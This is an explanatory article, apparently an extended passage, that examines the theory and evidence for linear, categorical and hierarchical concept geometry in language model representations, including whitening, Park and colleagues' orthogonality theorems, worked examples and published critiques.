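# The geometry of categorical and hierarchical concepts in language model representations

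## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept linearly?

A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions. Research on the geometry of concepts studies how the directions, lengths and angles of these arrows correspond to meaning. Much of it starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as gender or language corresponds to a direction in the space. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends that idea from pairs of opposites to categories (mammal, bird, fish) and hierarchies (a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal). The first version, posted in June 2024, won the best paper prize at the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop that July. A revision in October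 2024 added baselines. Park and colleagues presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2025 as an oral, a format reserved for the top 1.8% of submissions.

### From text to probabilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. LLaMA-2 has a single token for "king" but splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess" has no vector of its own.

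The last step of the calculation uses two kinds of vector. The context embedding λ(x) is the vector the model computes from the text x at its last layer. The unembedding vector γ(y) belongs to the token y and is the same for every text. Much of the evidence on hierarchies comes from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. It has 256,128 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers each, according to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026).

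To score a token, the model takes the dot product of the two vectors: it multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Suppose there were only three tokens, with dot products of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

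Comparing two tokens is simpler still, because the sum cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

So the odds of "queen" against "king" depend only on the context embedding and the difference between their unembedding vectors.

### The hypothesis and its limits

In the standard example, the step from "man" to "woman" in the vector space is close to the step from "king" to "queen", so adding the first step to "king" gives a point near "queen". A step that stays roughly the same from pair to pair defines a direction, and it seems natural to take that direction as the model's representation of gender.

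*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to work on word vectors in 2013. The name "linear representation hypothesis" became common much later. The survey counts five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The regularity does not hold consistently. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies like the one above and under 30% on a larger test.

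The linear representation hypothesis is false if it covers everything a network represents, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weaker claim that some features are directions has plenty of support, but it is very hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. They also point out that the formal theory applies to the last layer, because the softmax formula ties vectors to outputs only there, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

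### Making the hypothesis precise

Researchers had also used the word "linear" in different senses. Some meant that differences such as queen minus king all point the same way. Others meant that a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, could predict the concept from the context embedding. A third group meant that adding a suitable vector to the context embedding would change the concept in the output. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) aimed to show how these senses are related.

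They define a concept as a factor of variation that one can change in isolation, and they consider only binary contrasts, such as male and female. Two contrasts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable.

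A direction represents a binary contrast if adding it to the context embedding makes the target value more probable and leaves every causally separable concept unchanged. For example, let d be the direction for male-to-female, and replace λ(x) with λ(x) + c·d for some positive number c. By the formula for the odds, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" change by c times d·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) for any text, and this change must be positive. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" change by c times d·(γ(roi) − γ(king)), and this change must be zero.

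Each contrast therefore has two directions. One lies among the unembedding vectors, along differences such as queen minus king, and is for measuring the concept. The other, d, lies among the context embeddings and is for changing it. Nothing so far requires the two directions to be the same.

Park, Choe and Veitch looked for the measuring directions in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 contrasts that ranged from verb endings to translation. For each contrast, they averaged the differences over all word pairs but one, then checked whether the difference for the remaining pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the contrasts, the pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". This is decent evidence that shared directions exist, but it covers only words that are single tokens, and some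 contrasts had very few pairs (eleven for male and female).

### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

The ordinary Euclidean angle between two concept directions has no fixed meaning in a language model's representation space, so we can't use it to determine whether, for example, the directions for gender and language are at right angles.

Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context embedding by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every dot product unchanged, so the model's probabilities stay the same. Adding a constant vector to all the unembedding vectors also preserves the probabilities, because it changes every token's score by the same amount and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The training loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it is the same for all these versions of the vectors.

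A two-dimensional example shows the effect on angles. Let two word differences be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) sends them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A context embedding (a, b) becomes (a, b − a). Its dot products with the two differences are still a and b, so the model's behaviour is unchanged even though the angle is different.

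The definition of a representing direction still holds after such a change because it involves only dot products between the context side and the word side, but angles between two word differences are not preserved. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalise this to all invertible changes of coordinates, which preserve lines and subspaces but not angles or lengths. The common versions of the hypothesis don't depend on angles or lengths, but the evidence researchers offer for them, such as cosines and norms, does. A statement that two concepts are at right angles is therefore incomplete without a specified way to measure the angle, and the theory of hierarchies consists largely of such statements.

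### The causal inner product and whitening

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch choose one that puts any two causally separable concepts at right angles, and call it a causal inner product. It has the form uᵀMv for some matrix M. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a contrast's measuring direction by M gives the direction that changes the contrast. This is because the resulting vector has a positive dot product with the contrast's own word differences and a zero dot product with those of every separable contrast, which are the two conditions that define d.

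Finding M directly would mean estimating directions for a huge number of concepts. The authors get round this with an assumption about vocabulary. Draw a token at random, with every token equally likely. Learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary in this way, then the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how they vary together, narrows down M. The simplest candidate is the inverse of that matrix. Using it amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors:

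g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ).

Subtracting the mean centres the vectors on the origin. The matrix then shrinks them along directions of high variance and stretches them along directions of low variance, so that they vary equally in every direction. If the vectors had a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation, whitening would halve the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. Multiplying the context embeddings by the inverse matrix, ℓ(x) = Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ(x), keeps the probabilities unchanged. In these new coordinates, the ordinary dot product is the estimated causal inner product.

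In LLaMA-2, the estimate worked as intended, putting most pairs of contrasts nearly at right angles. The exceptions were mostly between related contrasts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages. Ordinary angles also did surprisingly well in that model, although the contrast between frequent and infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated ones. In Gemma-2B, ordinary angles failed to reflect meaning, but whitened ones still worked. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) similarly reports that a network trained to break the unembedding matrix into features learned no features with a coherent meaning when the researchers skipped whitening.

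Another experiment tested whether adding the converted directions changes the model's outputs. Given the text "Long live the", LLaMA-2 ranked "king" as the most likely next word. Adding more of the male-to-female direction to the context embedding moved "queen" into first place and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. In a separate test, the same direction raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but had little effect on capitalisation, barely changing the odds of "King" relative to "king".

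### Whitening as a choice

None of this shows that whitening is the only correct measure. Requiring right angles in a space with d dimensions leaves d numbers undetermined, or 2,048 for Gemma-2B. Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to one and admit they "do not have a principle" for preferring any particular values. The computer scientist David Bau, who explains the method in his lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), remarks that the proofs depend heavily on the definition of causal separability, and he suspects that the assumptions have gaps.

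Weighting every token equally is also a choice. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights words by how often they occur, which in one comparison on sentence-level tasks raised the score from 52.21 under uniform whitening to 66.92. This shows that the weighting can matter a great deal, but the comparison used word vectors rather than a language model's unembedding vectors, so it does not show that uniform whitening is wrong for the theory of concepts.

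*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) poses a more direct challenge by testing whether whitening helps transfer concepts between languages. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it compares real whitening with a fake version that stretches the space by the same amounts but along random directions. The real version beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the fake one 51.0%, so the particular directions in the unembedding covariance made no detectable difference for this task. The experiment did not test whether separable concepts are at right angles, so it does not contradict the original finding, but it weakens the case that whitening reveals a geometry with wider uses.

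Three of the 2024 paper's four authors have since moved towards a different geometry. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) see little reason to expect the space of context embeddings to be flat, and they measure closeness between two context embeddings by how similar their output probabilities are. No single matrix M can measure closeness this way across the whole space. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* develops the objection that whitening in so many dimensions puts nearly everything at right angles, including made-up concepts.

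### What directions cannot express

Even if one accepts whitening, binary contrasts cover only a small part of what words mean. The 2023 definitions need a pair of words to compare. Subtracting "king" from "queen", for example, gives the male-to-female direction. But "is an animal" is a binary feature, which a word either has or lacks, and it has no obvious pair. No word matches "dog" in every respect except being an animal, and "flower" and "car" are equally poor counterparts.

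Categories are also difficult to represent this way, because mammal, bird, reptile and fish are four values of one concept and a single direction has only two ends. One could treat each of the six pairs as a separate contrast, but mammal-to-bird and mammal-to-fish are not causally separable, so the causal inner product does not constrain the angle between them. Contrasts of this kind also don't describe how "mammal" relates to "animal".

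The biggest problem is that the 2023 paper defines each representation only up to a positive multiple, so its length is not fixed. A direction is enough for steering a model towards "queen", but not for adding or subtracting representations. Suppose that "mammal" points along (1, 0) and "bird" along (0, 1). If both vectors have length 1, the difference from mammal to bird is (−1, 1). If the bird vector has length 5, the difference is (−1, 5), which points in another direction. Without lengths, the difference between two concepts has no definite direction, so we can't ask whether the difference between "mammal" and "animal" is at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues therefore began their 2024 paper by giving binary features a definite length, and their results on categories and hierarchies depend on this.

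## What does the theory say about categories and hierarchies?

Park and colleagues associate each attribute w with the set Y(w) of tokens that have it. For example, Y(mammal) contains tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". Under their Definition 2, an attribute z is subordinate to w if every token in Y(z) is also in Y(w). Mammal is subordinate to animal because every mammal word is an animal word.

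A contrast can also be subordinate to a broader concept, if both of its ends fall under the same value of that concept. Parrot against eagle is subordinate to the category {mammal, bird, fish} because both are birds, but dog against eagle is not, because a dog is a mammal. Less intuitively, oak against rose is subordinate to "is an animal", because both fall under the value "not an animal".

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that this treats a concept as a list of members and leaves out the attributes that define it, such as having feathers or laying eggs. Xiong instead models a concept as the region of the space where all its defining attributes hold. The objection is fair, because nothing in Definition 2 requires the members of a set to have anything in common. For example, {dog, sandwich, running} counts as a child of any larger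 set that contains it. The proofs use only the sets, so they still hold, but they apply to meaningless concepts as well as meaningful ones.

### A stricter definition of representation

Under the 2023 definition, a direction that represents a concept must leave every causally separable concept unchanged. The choice between mammal and bird is not causally separable from "animal", because any word that names a mammal also names an animal. A direction could therefore meet the definition while pushing the model towards both animals in general and mammals in particular. Park and colleagues argue that such a direction would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

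Definition 3 therefore also requires the direction to leave every subordinate concept unchanged. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 20%, "sparrow" 10% and "oak" 70%. A step towards "animal" that multiplies the weight of both animal words by four changes the probabilities to about 42%, 21% and 37%. "Dog" is still twice as likely as "sparrow".

### How a concept gets a length

Theorem 4 shows that this stricter definition determines a length as well as a direction. Let u be a unit vector that represents "is an animal", and let g(y) be the unembedding vector of token y after whitening. Adding αu to the context embedding changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by α times u·(g(cat) − g(dog)). The choice between "cat" and "dog" is subordinate to "is an animal", so this change must be zero, which means g(cat) and g(dog) have the same dot product with u.

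The same argument applies to any two animal tokens, and to any two tokens outside the set, such as "flower" and "car". For an animal token against a non-animal token, the change must be positive. In this idealised picture, the dot product with u therefore takes only two values across the vocabulary, a higher one for all animal tokens, including "cat" and "dog", and a lower one for everything else.

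Let b be the gap between the two values. The model's probabilities depend only on differences between tokens, so we can move the origin to make the lower value zero. Each feature gives one linear equation for the origin, so in a d-dimensional space, d independent features determine a single origin that makes the lower value zero for all of them. In experiments, researchers subtract the average token instead, which makes little difference for small categories. For example, if 1% of tokens were animals, the other tokens would have the value −0.01b rather than 0.

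In Definition 5, the concept vector for "animal", written ℓ_animal, is the vector of length b that points along u. Its dot product is b² with every animal token and 0 with every other token. The perpendiculars from the animal tokens to the line through u all meet it at the same point, which is the tip of the concept vector.

Because the concept vectors have lengths as well as directions, subtracting one from another is meaningful. Adding ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal to the context embedding makes bird words more likely relative to mammal words without changing the odds among the remaining tokens.

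### Hierarchical orthogonality

Theorem 8 has four parts, all of which assume that the concept vectors exist:

- (a) A parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between child and parent: ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal.
- (b) A feature's vector is at right angles to any contrast subordinate to that feature: ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.
- (c) A contrast is at right angles to any contrast subordinate to it: ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.
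- (d) Successive steps down a hierarchy are at right angles: ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal.

The vectors for animal and mammal are not at right angles to each other, though this is a common misreading. Part (a) rearranges to ℓ_animal·ℓ_mammal = ‖ℓ_animal‖², which is always positive, and the cosine between parent and child equals the parent's length divided by the child's. Consistent with this, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that, averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the cosine was about 0.72 between parent and child and about zero between the parent and the difference between child and parent.

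The intuition, as *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) puts it, is that making a concept more specific should not interfere with the broader one. The proof of part (a) begins with the dot products between the tokens and the difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. By Theorem 4, these are:

- b²_mammal − b²_animal for mammal tokens;
- −b²_animal for other animal tokens;
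- 0 for everything else.

Adding the difference therefore raises the odds of mammals against other animals without changing the odds within either group. Park and colleagues conclude that the difference represents the contrast from "other animal" to "mammal". This contrast is subordinate to "is an animal", so moving along ℓ_animal cannot change it. They argue that, under the causal inner product, a vector that cannot change a contrast is at right angles to the vector that represents it, which gives part (a).

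For part (b), ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal are both at right angles to ℓ_animal, so their difference, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal, is too. For part (c), the choice between mammal and bird lies wholly outside "plant", so ℓ_plant is also at right angles to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. For part (d), part (a) implies that the squared length of each difference is the child's squared length minus the parent's. The squares of the steps from animal to mammal and from mammal to dog therefore add up to the square of the direct step from animal to dog, so by Pythagoras the two steps meet at a right angle.

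### The weak point in the proof

The proof of part (a) depends mainly on its last step. Park, Choe and Veitch defined the causal inner product so that causally separable concepts are orthogonal, but "animal" is not causally separable from the choice between mammals and other animals. The 2024 proof extends orthogonality to subordinate concepts without a separate argument.

The extension matters because Definition 3 constrains only the dot products between a concept vector and token vectors, while part (a) is about the angle between two vectors on the concept side. Yao and colleagues prove that any conversion between the two kinds of vector depends on the choice of coordinates unless one also chooses an inner product.

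Orthogonality can fail in a vocabulary of three tokens in a plane, where "oak" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "sparrow" at (1, 1). The vector (1, 0) satisfies Theorem 4 for animal because its dot product is 1 with both animals and 0 with "oak", and its length is 1. The vector for mammal is (1/2, −1/2). Its dot product is 1/2 with "dog" and 0 with the other two tokens, and its squared length is 1/2. Both vectors satisfy the theorem exactly, but the mammal vector minus the animal vector is (−1/2, −1/2), and its dot product with the animal vector is −1/2 rather than 0.

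Changing coordinates so that "sparrow" moves to (0, 1) restores the right angle. Whitening instead turns the three tokens into an equilateral triangle and makes the angle 120 degrees. Three tokens are a poor model of a real vocabulary, but the example shows that hierarchical orthogonality can fail even with exact concept vectors and whitening.

Part (a) does hold if the mammal vector is a weighted average of the mammal tokens. Each of those tokens has dot product b²_animal with ℓ_animal, so their average does too. Part (a) follows because b²_animal is the squared length of ℓ_animal. The condition fails in the three-token case because the only mammal token is (1, 0) and the mammal vector is a different vector.

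### An example with six tokens

In a simple example, six tokens, "dog", "cat", "sparrow", "eagle", "oak" and "rose", have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. "Dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Each concept vector is the mean of its tokens' vectors. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, the formula Park and colleagues use to estimate concept vectors also reduces to the mean when a concept's token vectors vary equally in every direction.

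This gives animal = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0), mammal = (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0), bird = (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and plant = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). Theorem 4 holds exactly. For example, the animal vector has dot product 1/4 with each of the four animals and 0 with each of the two plants, and its squared length is also 1/4.

The cosine between animal and mammal is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. (The resemblance to the measured 0.72 is a coincidence, because the value here depends only on mammals making up half of the animals.) All four parts of Theorem 8 hold:

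| Part | First vector | Second vector | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | animal = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0) | mammal − animal = (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (b) | animal = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0) | bird − mammal = (−1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (c) | animal − plant = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, −1/2, −1/2) | bird − mammal = (−1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (d) | mammal − animal = (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 0, 0) | dog − mammal = (1/2, −1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

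Vectors also get longer towards the bottom of the hierarchy. The squared lengths of animal, mammal and dog are 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

Mammal and bird, on the other hand, have a cosine of exactly 0. This conflicts with Park and colleagues' statement that their theory predicts a substantial similarity between siblings because both vectors contain the animal vector. Both do contain it, but the remaining parts of the two vectors can cancel the shared part's contribution to the cosine. Here mammal − animal is the exact opposite of bird − animal, and they cancel that contribution completely.

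Part (b) counts against the prediction. Bird and plant both lie outside mammal, so the contrast between them is subordinate to "is a mammal", and the mammal vector must be perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_plant. It therefore has the same dot product with ℓ_bird as with ℓ_plant. If siblings in a real model are more alike than unrelated concepts, the theorem does not explain why.

The arithmetic does not depend on what the six words mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this point with the letters a to f and invented categories: a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant". The post uses sums of tokens where the example above uses means. Part (a) fails with sums, because blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1 − 3 = −2, but holds with means, which give 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Theorem 8 therefore holds for any hierarchy, including an invented one, when all the tokens are at right angles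 to one another.

### Categories as polytopes

Park and colleagues represent a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} by the polytope whose corners are the concept vectors of its members (Definition 7). This definition makes no prediction, because any list of concept vectors spans a polytope, even the vectors for dog, sandwich and running.

Proposition 9 states that the corners for a category form a simplex, so three values give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. It assumes that the values are mutually exclusive and that, for every way of dividing the probability among them, some context embedding produces it. The proof for three values is by contradiction. If the corners lay on a single line, no movement along that line could make the third value more likely without changing the odds between the first two, so some divisions of the probability would be impossible. If the corners form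 a triangle, moving at right angles to the side that joins the first two can make the third value more likely while leaving those odds unchanged.

The condition about free variation is unnecessary. By Theorem 4, a "dog" token has a positive dot product with the dog vector and a zero dot product with the vector of any category that excludes it. No combination of those other vectors can therefore equal the dog vector, so exact vectors for mutually exclusive values always form a simplex. Even the vectors for dog, sandwich and running form a triangle, so a simplex doesn't show that the values belong to a natural category. Vectors for overlapping values may not form a simplex. In the six-token example, the mammal vector is the midpoint between the dog and cat vectors, so all three lie on a line.

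Simplices were more prominent in the early versions of the work. Park, Choe and colleagues' conference poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, presented categories in general as simplices. The published paper describes them as polytopes and keeps the simplex result in an appendix.

According to Corollary 10, projecting every token onto the space spanned by the differences between the polytope's corners sends all the tokens of one category to a single point and every token outside the categories to zero. If each concept vector is an average of its tokens, those points are the projected corners of the polytope. In the six-token example, the category {mammal, bird} has two corners and one difference, bird − mammal. "Dog" and "cat" both land at −1/2 along it, "sparrow" and "eagle" land at +1/2, and the two plants land at 0. This is a stronger claim than the definition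 of a polytope because it requires words as different as "dog" and "cat" to have the same projection.

### How the parts fit together

Hierarchical orthogonality lets one build a specific concept from the top down. In the example,

dog = animal + (mammal − animal) + (dog − mammal),

and the three terms are at right angles to one another. Each term adds one level of detail and leaves the levels above it alone.

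The same holds for whole categories. The corners for "dog", "cat", "sparrow" and "eagle" form a tetrahedron, and the animal vector runs from the origin to its centre, at right angles to every edge. Within the tetrahedron, the direction separating mammals from birds is at right angles to the one separating dogs from cats. Park and colleagues describe this structure as a direct sum of simplices. A direct sum combines spaces so that every vector has exactly one component in each. Here, two of the six dimensions represent animal and plant, one separates mammals from birds, and the other three separate dog from cat, sparrow from eagle and oak from rose, respectively.

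### What the theorems assume

These results assume that concept vectors exist, and exact ones are very unlikely in a real model. For a single feature in Gemma-2B, the vector's dot products with 256,128 tokens would have to take only two values. This requires more than 256,000 equalities to hold, but the vector has only 2,048 components. Definition 3 is this demanding because it treats any two tokens that both have the feature, or both lack it, as a concept that must not change, however unrelated the tokens are. Exact vectors for mutually exclusive features are also linearly independent, so Gemma-2B can have at most 2,048 of them. Park and colleagues expect real representations to satisfy the theory only approximately.

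The theory also requires every token to be either in a category or out of it. This is a problem for tokens with several meanings, such as "rose", which is both a flower and the past tense of "rise", because a token has one vector for all its meanings. Concepts that no set of single tokens captures are even harder to fit into the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives sycophancy and truthfulness as examples.

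Finally, the proofs hold only for the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question.

The theorems are also exact. They don't limit how far from perpendicular two vectors can be when the dot products are only roughly equal, so the size of the deviation in a real model has to be measured.

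## Do the measurements show real structure, or would random concepts look the same?

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B using WordNet, a database that arranges English word senses in a hierarchy from general to specific. They kept the senses that cover at least 50 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which gave 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Where a parent had only one child, they merged the two, and where a child had several parents, they used one of them. They also ran the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

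The results mostly agree with the theory, but meaningless concepts can produce some of the same numbers, so each result has to be compared with what random vectors would give.

### Estimating a concept vector

The simplest estimate of the mammal vector is the average of the vectors for all mammal tokens. Park and colleagues instead used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which the tokens' average is large compared with their spread. Suppose the vectors for a concept's tokens average (1, 1), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The fitted vector is about (0.29, 1.18), which is closer to the second axis because the tokens vary less along it.

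A few dozen tokens are too few to determine the spread in 2,048 dimensions, so the researchers used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards an equal spread in every direction. They say the fitted vectors are similar to plain averages, so calculations with averages are a reasonable guide to what the tests can show.

### Held-out words

To test whether concept vectors exist, Park and colleagues fitted each one to 70% of the concept's tokens and projected the other 30% onto it. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for every token with the feature and 0 for every other token. The fitted tokens average 1 by construction, so only the held-out tokens test the theory. In Gemma-2B, the projections were close to 1 for held-out tokens and close to 0 for random tokens. Most verb concepts gave the same result, as did most noun concepts in LLaMA-3.

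As a control, the researchers then randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors to tokens and repeated the analysis. The held-out projections fell to about 0. This is strong evidence that the words for a concept have something in common in the model, because otherwise a vector fitted to some mammal words would not generalize to the others.

The test on held-out tokens is weaker evidence for Theorem 4, which requires every animal token to have the same projection. The projections varied from token to token, and varied even more when the researchers used plain averages. The word lists also include plurals, so "dog" can be among the fitted tokens while "dogs" is among the held-out ones, which makes the test easier than one on entirely new words.

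### Similar siblings

Concepts that are close together in WordNet also have similar vectors, including siblings such as mammal and bird, which share a parent but no tokens. After shuffling, parents and children still had similar vectors because the child's tokens were still among the parent's, but siblings no longer did.

The sibling result is hard to explain by chance. If mammal and bird tokens had nothing in common, their averages would be nearly at right angles, as in the six-token example. Park and colleagues say their theory predicts the similarity, because the mammal and bird vectors are each the animal vector plus a part at right angles to it. The prediction also requires that these remaining parts don't cancel the shared one, which they did in the six-token example. The result is therefore more direct evidence for a component shared by related words than for the right angles.

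### Changing the odds between words

Another test measured whether adding a contrast such as plant-to-animal to the context embedding changes that contrast and leaves narrower ones alone. The effect on the log-odds is the same for every text, so Park and colleagues could calculate it directly from the token vectors, and they generated no text. They reported three examples, with the mean change and standard deviation over all token pairs:

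| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile commonly rise or fall by a factor of three.

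The researchers estimated these vectors from all of each concept's tokens, so there were no held-out words, and the table has no shuffled control. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests that for two unrelated sets of 100 tokens, the difference between their averages would have a length of about 6.4. Whitening makes the variance 1 in each of 2,048 directions, so a token's squared length averages 2,048. If the tokens are all at right angles, the average of each set has a squared length of 2,048/100, or about 20.5, and the difference between the two averages has a squared length of about 41.

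Adding a vector of length 1 along this difference changes the log-odds between the two sets by 6.4 on average. It leaves the average odds between two subsets of the same set unchanged, and the standard deviation over pairs is about 1.4. Sets with no shared meaning can therefore reproduce the plant-to-animal row, and two such sets of 156 tokens would match its 5.13 almost exactly. The other two rows, at 9.83 and 14.42, exceed the roughly 9.0 that even sets of 50 tokens, the smallest size allowed, would give. This suggests that the words in those rows share a component, unless their vectors are unusually long.

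### The same pictures from nonsense

Satvik Golechha and four co-authors set out the main objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 ICLR blog article that began as forum posts in 2024. They ran the original code on six groups of emotion words and on five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated words each, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They also replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. All of these tests produced diagrams much like the originals.

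The critics' explanation starts from the fact that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022. Whitening strengthens this effect by removing directions in which the whole vocabulary varies together. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put every token at right angles to every other, and Theorem 8 would then hold exactly, even for invented categories such as "bleggs" and "rubes". Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so the critics expect the theorem to hold only approximately for invented categories in that model.

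The diagrams would look much the same for random concepts. One of the original figures plots words in the plane of the animal and mammal vectors, and mammals score highly on both. A comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the animal vector was computed partly from mammal words, so any set inside a larger set would produce this picture. The version made with random categories has the same property, because its horizontal axis is computed from all of those categories together.

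The critics are also right that random categories form simplices, such as triangles and tetrahedra, because a few random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on a common line or plane. Park replied that the main contribution was to give the vectors a length, and that the theory also predicts that the tokens of each category gather at the corners. He acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed.

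The size of a simplex is more informative than its existence. A forum reader drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. This is expected if animal words share a component, because averaging shrinks unrelated parts but preserves shared ones. However, the check was informal, and the length of an average also depends on how many tokens are averaged.

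### Joy and sadness

The critics expected joy and sadness, as opposites, to point in opposite directions, but the joy words clustered around zero on the sadness axis. They concluded that a transformation with this effect is a poor tool for studying models, because moving away from sadness would no longer steer a model towards joy. An early caption also described the sadness vector as perpendicular to sadness minus joy.

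Park replied that the diagram could not show this, because the critics had not estimated a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from their word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference vector, sadness minus joy, was 0.68, an angle of about 47 degrees. The caption was therefore wrong, and the vectors for joy and sadness are slightly alike.

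A positive cosine between the joy and sadness vectors is reasonable because they are supposed to represent separate binary features, "is a joy word" and "is a sadness word". Both kinds of word become more likely in a sentence where an emotion word fits. In the theory, the difference between the two vectors represents the opposition between joy and sadness, so one would steer from sadness to joy by adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector. Subtracting only the sadness vector would make sadness words less likely without favouring joy words.

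*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives some independent support to the wider worry about whitening. It compared people's ratings of words with the words' projections onto feature vectors in language models. Without whitening, the cosines between the feature vectors correlated at 0.76 with the corresponding correlations in the human ratings. Whitening weakened the match between projections and ratings, which suggests that it removes some meaningful departures from right angles.

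### Testing the right angles

The central prediction, part (a) of Theorem 8, is that the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's vector is at right angles to the parent's vector. Park and colleagues found cosines close to zero across the noun hierarchy, and also for verbs and for LLaMA-3. The cosines were no longer close to zero when they centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them.

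The first version of the paper had no good check on whether chance could explain the measurements, and Park has agreed that its baselines were insufficient. The October 2024 revision added three baselines.

The first baseline replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosines moved far from zero. The paper treats this as evidence that the original result is not just a by-product of high dimensions. This inference is mistaken, because unrelated concepts that are nearly orthogonal would also produce cosines far from zero. Suppose the child c and the random parent p are at right angles and have equal length. Then (c − p)·p = −‖p‖², and c − p is √2 times as long as p, so the cosine between c − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The baseline does show that using the real parent matters, but the reason could be the tokens that parent and child share rather than their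 meaning.

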